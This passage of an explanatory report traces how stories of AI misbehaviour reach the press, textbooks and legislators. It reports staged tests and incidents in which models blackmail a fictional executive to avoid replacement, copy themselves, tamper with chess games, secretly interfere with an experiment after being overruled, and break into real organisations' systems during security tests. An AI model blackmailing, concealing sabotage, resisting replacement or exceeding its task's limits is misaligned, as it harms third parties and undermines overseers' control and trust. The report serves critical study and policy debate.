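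Anthropic listed several reasons for caution. Its researchers had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The scenarios forced models to choose between failure and harm, which real workplaces seldom do. They also placed the important facts close together, so a model might have used the affair simply because it was there. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

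Another result makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as role-play. In one version of the scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. If those statements reflect how the model processed the scenario, tests could understate how often it would blackmail in a real situation. Anthropic warned that the statements might not reflect this, because a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reaches an answer.

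### What newer models do

Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's tests, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic changed the training data and methods, and found that teaching principles together with examples of good conduct worked better than examples alone. The 2025 blackmail story therefore doesn't describe current Claude models.

The perfect scores are not conclusive, because newer models may recognise the scenario. Anthropic has published the code for it, and newspapers have described it widely. Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it wrote that it was in a test.

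Other staged tests continue to produce failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for them in newer models from six companies. In one simulation, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment, but its team had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Eleven other models concealed interference only once in 220 runs combined, though most sometimes interfered openly. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors, but then refused to falsify the board's minutes. Helping to hide the payment is closer to human misuse of an AI than to an AI pursuing its own aims.

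Lynch and colleagues warn that they were looking for failures and had tailored some scenarios to particular models, so readers cannot use their rates to rank the companies. They also cite a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him reverse the decision. In 2026 models also broke into real outside systems during security tests, as a later section describes. Such cases are better evidence about actual use than any number of fictional scenarios.

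### The comparison with talking apes

The most detailed criticism of this research comes from people who work on AI safety themselves. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) was written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

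One of the ape researchers' anecdotes was that a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who at first shared the researchers' excitement, recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and his trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumbled, repeated request for an orange.

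Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. Too many claims rest on striking examples, and many studies have no adequate comparison condition or clear account of what would count as scheming. Researchers also describe the results in words like "pretending", which suit people better than programs. A sinister setting can also make an ordinary result look frightening. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered after being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. But when a model wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, people treat that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

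This criticism fits the TaskRabbit story very well, since the story describes one chosen run in which a researcher supplied a crucial hint. But the critics wrongly wrote that the transcript was not publicly available. It was, although ARC had redacted part of the prompt.

The blackmail study is less open to criticism because Anthropic reported rates as well as examples and ran a control version in which no model blackmailed anyone. The control shows that threats and conflicting goals cause the behaviour in this scenario, but not that they would do so in a less contrived one. Summerfield and colleagues raise another objection, comparing a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

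Summerfield and colleagues answer several objections from researchers who fear a catastrophe. One objection is that a single example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They reply with the analogy of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake or an attempt to cheat, and only a repeated pattern can show which. They concede that AI, unlike apes, improves quickly, so a rough early report is sometimes worth publishing. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

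### What a model can do and how often it will

Anthropic accepts much of this. It stated that its study gave no evidence that models have "a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously", and claimed only to have shown that such behaviour is possible. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs of one scenario, but that figure does not measure how likely an office assistant built on Claude is to blackmail its user, just as a crash test does not measure how often drivers hit walls.

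That is a good defence of the test, but it applies only to retellings that make clear it was a test. Fortune (2025) did so in June, when it described "a highly engineered experiment" and quoted Anthropic's statement about forced choices. A month earlier, Fortune had published Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. The headline does not mention a test, although the summary beneath it does.

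Editors could change the impression a story gave by adding or cutting a few words in its headline. In late June 2025 the news agency AFP distributed a story by Urbain (2025), *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*. Fortune's headline continued "during stress-testing scenarios", but Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, left those words out. Both versions said Claude "lashed back" by blackmailing an engineer. This wording implies anger that is not in the record and omits that the engineer was fictional.

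Salib's *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), published in the legal publication Lawfare, has an alarming title and a subtitle that begins "In recent simulations". The title refers to a further experiment by Anthropic, in which most of the ten models it reported on sometimes cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived". The words "might" and "simulations" keep Salib's version within the evidence, but only for people who read past the title.

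Harari presents the run as something GPT-4 thought of by itself, even though it was assisted. In January 2026, he told business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", which is a claim about what AI wants, although the test was of what a model can do.

### Do the models want to survive?

Another staged test often cited in this argument comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. In 2024 it found that some models would try to copy themselves to another server when they faced replacement. Apollo had instructed them to pursue a goal at all costs, which many retellings leave out.

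Palisade Research, another testing group, asked models to beat a very strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead. Summerfield and colleagues accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to tamper in 74% of games, but object that Palisade defined hacking to include unexpected moves, which may have just been bad ones.

At London's Royal Institution in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a story about a chatbot copying itself and concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta replied that the chatbot in Apollo's test cared about its goal only because a human had told it to. When Quanta asked Hinton about the story, he said it came from a paragraph in the system card for Claude 4, so it is unclear whether they were discussing the same test.

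Hinton also gave Quanta an argument that does not depend on any test. He argued that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, try to survive even if nobody asks it to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that this is an old assumption about intelligence and a poor description of how people behave. A person fetching a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody can interfere.

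Anthropic's results do not fully support either side. GPT-4.1's behavior fits Hinton's argument quite well, since it often resorted to blackmail when replacement threatened its assigned goal and never did when it had no such goal. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with no assigned goal, which conflicts with Quanta's conclusion that AI systems will not trick people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to.

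But a wish to survive cannot explain all of the models' behavior either. In a related experiment, Anthropic assured the models that nobody would replace them, and all 16 still leaked confidential documents at least once when the fictional company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic could not tell whether models that blackmailed someone without an assigned goal did so because of something like self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the setup.

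A blackmail email does the same damage whether or not the AI system that sent it wants to survive. Mitchell doubts that these systems want anything, but told Quanta that giving them access to a bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

### Are the stories marketing?

Some critics think AI companies publish frightening stories to make their products seem powerful. Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab reported that critics had called Anthropic's safety disclosures "spin". He quoted Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who thought Anthropic was getting "exactly what it hoped for" from the breathless coverage. Quanta first suggests that such stories are "perhaps" good advertising, but later in the same essay it calls them "marketing copy", turning a guess into a finding, as happened with the tank legend.

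Some evidence supports the charge. System cards are voluntary, as Quanta points out, so companies choose what to put in them. OpenAI left out the help that ARC gave GPT-4, and the omission made the model look more capable than it was. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" when it announced its blackmail study, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. That phrase sounds more impressive, and more sinister, than the caveats in the full report.

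Other evidence counts against the claim that companies use these stories to exaggerate their products' powers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had failed at the larger task, which it could have left out. ARC, which had no model to sell, then published the transcript that undermined the story. Anthropic reported that its own model tied for the highest blackmail rate in a comparison with its competitors, a result that could put off businesses thinking of letting the model read their email. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute also study such behaviour, and neither sells a chatbot.

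Hinton is also hard to explain with the marketing theory. He left Google in 2023, and his answer to Quanta shows that he can give reasons for his belief that AI systems will try to survive. But he took his example from a company's system card, which shows that a company's account can spread through people who have nothing to sell.

A desire for publicity may well have influenced how OpenAI and Anthropic worded these stories, but none of the critics has produced evidence that it was the reason for running the tests. A commercial motive also would not make the blackmail results false. Anthropic released its code, so other researchers can run the scenario, change the parts they find contrived, and see whether the model still resorts to blackmail.

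## How the stories entered courses, textbooks and official reports

The boat race, Amazon's hiring tool and the TaskRabbit worker all appear in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). The committee prepared it as background for a hearing on 27 May 2025 and gave a source for every case, so readers can check the wording of each story against the record.

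### Both groups of stories in one paper

The committee divides AI into two kinds. Automated decision systems, such as COMPAS, score or classify people to guide a decision. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The committee calls the risks of decision systems "concrete, common". It considers those of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but adds that the consequences could be catastrophic.

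It illustrates these risks with fifteen examples, eleven about decision systems that discriminate or do not work and four about models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Separate pages cover human misuse, such as an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons within six hours. The table compares eight of the fifteen examples with the original records.

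| Case | Source the committee cites | What it keeps | What it drops or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's hiring tool | Dastin's Reuters report | Ten years of résumés, mostly from men | Drops Amazon's denial and the near-random results; has Amazon give up in 2015, though the team lasted until about early 2017 |
| Health-cost program | The 2019 study in *Science* | Lower spending on Black patients | Never states that the program predicted costs |
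| COMPAS | ProPublica | The unequal error rates | Drops Northpointe's reply and the Florida setting |
| Asthma rule | A book by Brian Christian | The reason for the pattern, which was extra care | Blames "one of the most accurate models"; researchers found the rule in a simpler, readable system |
| Boat race | The same book | The circling, the fires and the higher score | Drops OpenAI; turns targets into power-ups |
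| TaskRabbit | OpenAI's system card | The test setting and the lie | Drops the testers' instruction to hire someone, and their help |
| Self-copying | Apollo Research's paper | The experiment and the planned replacement | Drops the instruction to pursue a goal at all costs |
| Chess | An article in *Time* | That models cheated only sometimes | Drops Palisade's name and the rates for each model |

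All eight events happened, but as far as anyone can tell, the one in the tank legend did not. The committee chose the asthma rule, which is documented, to show that a program can learn a misleading pattern.

The shortening distorts the staged tests most. The committee writes that GPT-4 tried to hire a person "in order to evade" a CAPTCHA, and that the self-copying suggested "a goal of self-preservation". Readers would naturally assume that the models came up with these plans or goals themselves. The committee adds that the behaviours occurred in research settings and that experts disagree about the danger. This caveat stops readers from mistaking the tests for accidents in ordinary use, which affects how likely they think such harm is. It does less to correct their idea of the type of risk, because a model in a laboratory can still have aims of its own.

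The health program went wrong by using cost as a proxy for need. The committee, however, introduces its discrimination cases, including this one, with the saying "garbage in, garbage out" and explains that biased data produce biased results. A legislator who took that explanation at face value might ask for better data, which would not have helped.

Several pages after its account of the COMPAS dispute, in a passage on auditing, the committee quotes Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, who counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and calls them mutually exclusive. The committee doesn't connect this to the dispute, so a reader could finish the paper without realising that ProPublica and Northpointe had been using different definitions.

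The cases also don't give enough support to the committee's labels for the two groups of risks. Eleven examples show that faulty decision systems exist, but not that they are common. The committee also cites broader evidence from a study of 47 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or prospects. The study found that these tools often fall well short of their promised benefits, though it concerns usefulness more than discrimination. The label "remote" is hard to reconcile with the committee's own quotation from Anthropic, which expected powerful AI "perhaps as early as the end of 2026". The caveat about research settings is also out of date, since models broke into real outside systems in 2026.

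The committee's pages on loss of control omit one famous story, Claude's blackmail of a fictional engineer. Anthropic had reported it that same month, probably too late for the committee to use, whereas the boat race story was more than eight years old.

### The boat's route to Sacramento

The committee took the boat example from *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular book by Brian Christian, rather than from OpenAI's 2016 post. The asthma rule also came from Christian's book. Writers can find an example of a medical program going wrong and one of a badly chosen goal within a few chapters of each other there.

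Two other general books supplied four more cases. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was the source for three of them:

- A tool for choosing which families social workers should investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had learned only from families who used public services, so it disproportionately targeted poor ones.
- Several states adopted a criminal risk score whose makers had trained it on only 452 defendants, all from Ohio.
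- A program in Toronto left beaches open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

The fourth came from the journalist Hilke Schellmann's *The Algorithm* (2024). She consistently got high marks from a hiring tool when she read it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

Books account for six of the fifteen cases. Taking cases from a book saves a committee a great deal of searching, but it also means relying on the book's selection. Narayanan and Kapoor had good reason to collect failures, since they argue that predictive AI "often does not work at all", a line the committee quotes.

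The boat story changed in several ways between OpenAI's post and the committee's paper. The committee centers the story on Dario Amodei and introduces him as the head of Anthropic, a company that did not exist at the time of the experiment. It mentions neither OpenAI, where he then worked, nor his co-author Jack Clark. It also says the boat circles in "a harbor with replenishing power-ups", while OpenAI described targets in a lagoon. These changes could have originated in the book or in the committee's summary of it.

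The power-ups also appear in Rogero's 2026 review of reward hacking, which cites the DeepMind article by Krakovna and colleagues. That article describes green blocks, so Rogero probably got the power-ups from another source. The source a writer cites may not be where the writer first met the story. Shared details like the power-ups can help trace how the story spread, just as scholars use shared copying errors to work out which manuscript was copied from which.

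These slips don't change the lesson of the boat race. A more important problem is that the committee omits OpenAI's suggested remedies, such as learning from human players. Instead, it compares the boat to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", as Wiener had compared computers in 1960, and then warns that such misalignment "could prove catastrophic" as AI takes on critical roles. It moves from a video game to a catastrophe in two sentences, without evidence about how likely one is to lead to the other. The committee also leaves out the end of Goethe's poem, in which the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom with a few words.

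### The hiring tool's route through the White House

The Amazon story reached official documents earlier. In October 2022 the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* set out five principles for automated systems and used short cases to show why each was needed. The chapters on safety and discrimination contain sixteen cases, most of which don't name the company.

The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* describes a hiring tool that learned from a company's mostly male workforce and then "rejected women applicants". But according to Dastin's Reuters report, which the endnote cites, the tool learned from applicants' résumés and gave some women's résumés lower ratings. "Rejected" implies that the tool denied women a chance at a job, when it is unclear how much the tool influenced hiring.

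The story changed again on the day of the launch. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) listed the tool among the "real-world consequences" in the document, but reported that it had "learned" that employees were mostly men, whereas the White House had said it learned what the employees were like. The National Law Review, a legal news site, quoted the White House's sentence as a real-world example for employers. People could now cite the US government for a story that originally came from five anonymous people.

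Nelson (2022), a senior official in the White House science office, told the launch audience in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering* that algorithms had "screened out qualified candidates who aren't like others in the company", including women and Hispanic applicants. She named no system and may not have had Amazon's in mind, but listeners who knew the Amazon story would probably have taken it as an example of what she described.

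The White House handled other cases with more care. It explained that the makers of the health program had used the cost of past care to predict future needs, and why this put Black patients at a disadvantage. It also reported a remedy, which was to predict active chronic illness or avoidable emergency costs instead. For criminal justice, the discrimination chapter used a risk tool for people in federal custody instead of the better-known COMPAS. The Justice Department had published a review showing that the tool overestimated the risk of reoffending for some groups of color and, on some of its measures of violent crime, underestimated it for others. An agency's findings about its own tool are harder to dismiss than a contested newspaper analysis, so drafters can sometimes find a stronger case than the famous one.

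A newer story may be joining the standard anecdotes. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An independent study in 2021 found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and gave many false alarms. The White House and Axios cited the story in 2022, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited it in 2025. The sepsis story is better evidence of harm than the Amazon story, because hospitals were relying on the program with real patients and outside researchers measured its errors.

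### What other official reports chose

By contrast, *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, does not mention the boat, the TaskRabbit worker, COMPAS or Amazon's tool in its main text or notes. It cites the GPT-4 system card, which contains the TaskRabbit story, but to make a different point.

The British paper mentions specification gaming only in a note, which gives three cases. The first is the robot claw that seemed to be holding a ball. In the second, an image program hid information about the original picture in an almost invisible pattern in the new one. In the third, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but instead produced an antenna that picked up signals from its surroundings. The main text says only that AI systems often use their abilities in unexpected ways, so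 a minister who skipped the notes would have missed the stories.

The British writers also used "misaligned" more broadly than most people who tell these stories. They called discrimination caused by a biased model "a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. They added that organisations were already using misaligned systems, such as medical programs that misdiagnosed patients and recommendation systems that led people to more extremist content. The California committee kept decision systems and frontier models apart for most of its paper, but listed bias among the harms that arise from "misalignment" when it summarised the first *International AI Safety Report*.

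That report, published in January 2025, covers bias mainly through groups of studies and a table of the stages at which bias can enter a system, with generic examples such as a hiring dataset that reflects past preferences. One named case is Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of the Second World War with diverse ethnicities and women of colour as American senators of the 1800s, probably because of an attempt to make its pictures more diverse. Unlike the Amazon story, this case shows that a remedy for bias can cause new errors. The report also covers the proofs that some definitions of fairness conflict, and adds that researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, since a system can sometimes nearly meet several definitions at once.

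For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the writers narrowed the subject to risks that arise in the most capable systems and left bias to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. The change has a sensible purpose, but it removes a whole group of stories. Among the cases in the section on loss of control are these:

- An agent that had learned to collect a coin, always in the same place, went to the old place and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.
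- A game-playing AI explained a delay by falsely claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend.
- An early version of a well-known chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you".

The 2026 report also uses the Apollo study that the California committee cited, but describes it much more carefully. It states that models disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". It says the files that one model copied were only "represented to it as its own", so readers can see that the model did not really copy itself, although the committee's version implies that it did. However, the report mentions the "at all costs" instruction only with the oversight result, not with the copying. It adds that models showing such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

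| Official text | Cases of bias or faulty prediction | Cases of specification gaming, deception or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2022 | Hiring tool, health program, predictive policing, sepsis program, federal risk tool | Outside its focus on automated decisions |
| UK government, 2023 | Medical misdiagnosis, extremist recommendations | Claw, hidden image data and antenna, all in a note |
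| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Gemini's historical pictures, groups of studies | Opens with early warnings from Turing, I. J. Good and Wiener |
| California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025 | Hiring tool, health program, COMPAS, asthma rule, sepsis program and six others | Boat, TaskRabbit, self-copying, chess |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Outside its scope | Coin, girlfriend excuse, chatbot threats, self-copying |

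These five texts show that the stories recur in official documents over several years, but they are all in English and too small a sample to estimate what share of official documents use the stories. The California paper stands out because it contains so many of the famous cases.

### What students learn from

The boat is also the subject of a classroom exercise, a Broadview Press case study that accompanies the textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* and cites OpenAI's post directly. The case study separates what the researchers wanted, the proxy they used and what the boat did. Students then consider how they would have designed the experiment, and whether human demonstrations or feedback, which were OpenAI's remedies, might have helped. They also decide what the case implies for driverless cars and robots, whereas the California committee decides this for its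 readers. None of the questions is about how often such failures happen.

Other books teach the same point with invented examples. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the widely used university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes an imaginary vacuum-cleaning robot that earns points for the dirt it collects. The robot can score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell uses the story of King Midas. Readers are unlikely to mistake Midas for evidence about how often AI fails, and an openly invented robot has no factual record for later writers to distort. But a sceptical student can reply that no real engineer would make such a mistake, which is harder to say about the boat.

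Teaching material also reaches legislators directly. The California committee twice quotes *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The committee used the book's warnings about persuasive AI and about people who might use powerful systems to suppress dissent, but none of the standard anecdotes.

Researchers have studied computing ethics courses, but no published study seems to count how often particular cases appear in them. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) examined 24 syllabuses, 18 of them for graduate courses, found through a conference and online searches. The study used a small sample so that each syllabus could be examined closely. It looked for themes and did not count anecdotes.

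Some subjects appear to have entered courses before their well-known stories were published. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes a Harvard programme that added short ethics sessions to fourteen computing courses between early 2017 and spring 2018. One of these courses, on data analysis, had a session on diversity and equal opportunity in automated hiring. Reuters did not publish the Amazon story until October 2018, so it cannot have been the reason Harvard introduced the subject, though it gave later teachers a vivid example of something they already had reason to cover.

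### Why writers reuse cases, and what it costs

The official texts do not explain the choice of one case over another, but a standard anecdote has clear advantages. It can be told in two or three sentences, comes with a source, and has usually been in print for years without being retracted. A new case needs checking, and the company involved may dispute it. A legislative aide who cites a well-reviewed book or the White House also shares the blame with that source if the story turns out to be wrong.

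Repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The accounts of the hiring tool in the White House's document, on Axios and in the California paper all depend on Dastin's five sources and what Amazon told him. Readers would have to follow the notes back to discover this, and busy officials have little reason to do so for a story they already accept.

Corrections also spread more slowly than the stories. The transcript of the TaskRabbit test had been online for at least a year when the California committee published its paper, but the committee cited OpenAI's system card, which leaves out the human help. Its account was therefore misleading, although the citation was correct. Using the original source is good practice, but in this case a different organisation later published a fuller record.

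A familiar case can also end up under the wrong heading. The California committee puts the boat under "loss of control", shortly before it discusses models that lied or copied files. Nobody at OpenAI lost control of the boat, and the researchers could have switched it off at any time. The boat case shows that a score can be a poor proxy for a goal. Ordinary decision systems have this problem too, including the health program in the other half of the same paper. If the committee had put those two cases side by side, its members could have seen that a badly chosen target can harm patients today, even if the system has no aims of its own.

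## What legislators did with the stories, 2023 to 2026

On 25 June 2025, about a week after Anthropic published its blackmail study, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned the company about it at a hearing on competition with China. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a witness and two members use Anthropic's experiments to make quite different points.

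### The blackmail test at a hearing on China

Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's post about the boat and was now Anthropic's head of policy, told the story first. He said that the company in the test was fictional, that the situation was extreme, and that such behaviour had not yet appeared in the real world. But he said Claude had threatened the executive "in an attempt to preserve itself", a motive Anthropic's study had not established.

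Clark used the story to argue for federal testing of AI models and tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He said Americans could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. The study gives little support for that contrast, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, stressed that he was describing an experiment, and noticed that Claude had made no effort to check whether the damaging information was true. He worried that his own computer "could turn on me" and use his banking data. He asked Clark whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

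Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. He suggested looking for the same behaviour in Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that people can build a hidden trigger into a model. He said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for one, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

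Dunn had most of the facts right, but Clark's answer did not address how likely the harm was. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that companies should publish such research but objected that this "doesn't actually explain why you shouldn't worry". Clark had given the committee a better reason not to worry in his opening statement, where he said the behaviour came from an extreme test and had not appeared in ordinary use.

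Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army" (thezvi pointed out that it was not from that film). He then turned to China's efforts to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and said it would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He treated the film's machines, which have aims of their own, as the same threat as a government misusing AI to spy on people. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and obey the law.

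Krishnamoorthi later asked about Anthropic's experiment with the emergency alert. In his version, an AI named Alex chose to let "Kyle the human" die to save itself. Clark answered that models sometimes do such things in extreme scenarios. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark said, "Correct," without repeating "sometimes". Neither man mentioned that Kyle was fictional.

The members who were alarmed did not all favor the same policy. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He was mainly worried that China might win, and he then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down.

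### What senators had heard in 2023

Two years earlier, senators had fewer cases to discuss. At a hearing in July 2023, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said that people kept telling him AI was "scary". He could describe its benefits, but "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control held their attention. He added that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced these fears.

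Stuart Russell, one of the witnesses, used King Midas to explain badly chosen goals, as he had in his books. His real-world example was social media, where he said that programs trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate their users. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the boat post and by then headed Anthropic, spoke mainly about biological weapons in his opening statement. Blumenthal asked him about AutoGPT, which used chatbots to take actions on the internet. Amodei said that such systems were not yet very effective but were an early sign of what was to come.

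Senators from both parties repeatedly cited Congress's own record on social media. Blumenthal, Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn said or implied that lawmakers had acted too late to protect the public, especially children. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the same comparison at the 2025 House hearing. This story is about slow legislators and powerful companies, so it gives a reason to act quickly on AI but doesn't explain how an AI system goes wrong.

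Two proposals from the 2023 hearing became more relevant later. Russell proposed a kill switch whose use would be mandatory if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself. Blumenthal suggested requiring AI companies to report failures, as airlines do, and all three witnesses agreed.

### The break-ins of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most of the AI misbehaviour that legislators discussed came from films, forecasts or staged tests. Then several developers disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organisations.

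OpenAI reported the first case on 21 July. It was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse (OpenAI, 2026). The test ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. This was specification gaming, with Hugging Face as the victim, because the models took the answers instead of working them out.

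The news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The model's task in each exercise was to break into an invented target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the exercises.

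The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, decided that it was still in a simulation, and released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. The third, an experimental model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

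In July Anthropic called these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case from January, it changed its assessment and judged that the models had been misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the setting was not a simulation, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The experimental model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most re-runs. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

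Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which also tested Meta's models. Google later confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

In the blackmail study, Anthropic invented the secret, the threat and the victim. In the break-ins, developers asked for attacks on invented or isolated targets, but the models harmed real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. People can therefore no longer say that models do such things only in fiction.

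The break-ins are weaker evidence about everyday use because the developers had asked for attacks and left out safeguards that protect their public products. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate applies only to one company's security tests, and Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case.

### "Escaped containment"

OpenAI's models did escape from an environment that OpenAI had isolated. Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open, and the company wrote that none of them had deliberately tried to get out. A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the same problem and not a "sandbox escape" (a sandbox is an isolated place for testing software).

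Some coverage, such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), explained that a misunderstanding had left the test connected to the internet. Other articles described an escape. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, fits OpenAI's case much better. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* attributed to Anthropic the statement that the models "managed to escape", which is hard to reconcile with the company's post. Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, wrote that both companies' systems had "escaped containment".

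Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, introduced a different error in a letter to Meta. Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that in each incident the models had planned and carried out an attack "without specific tasking direction". The developers had told the models to carry out attacks, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Her summary leaves out the developers' instruction, so the whole idea seems to come from the model, as it does in many versions of the TaskRabbit story. Her questions were more careful. She asked Meta for the full instructions, and asked whether the model could have solved the task as designed and whether the design had encouraged the behaviour.

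"Misconfiguration" can mislead people too. It explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic's September account does not support the idea that better network security would solve the problem, as someone who heard only about the open connection would expect, or that the model wanted to be free, as someone who heard only about an escape would imagine.

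### The letters and the bills

On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Rozen reported that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. In the letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the members correctly described the misunderstanding with Irregular and what Anthropic had told its models. They called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails, and asked 17 questions.

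One question concerned the weakest point in Anthropic's July account, its reliance on the models' written reasoning to conclude that they believed they were in a simulation. The members cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often leaves out what is driving a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had checked its conclusion in any other way.

A month later, Anthropic reported that it had re-run parts of the incidents and studied the models' internal activity. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The letter may not have caused this, because Anthropic was already discussing an outside review with METR in July. But the members had found a real flaw by reading the disclosure closely.

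Two bipartisan bills were already before the House. One was the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors included Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to CFO Dive, the act would require reports of critical safety incidents and create a senior post for AI security in the Commerce Department. The department could also suspend or restrict an advanced model if it found in writing that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

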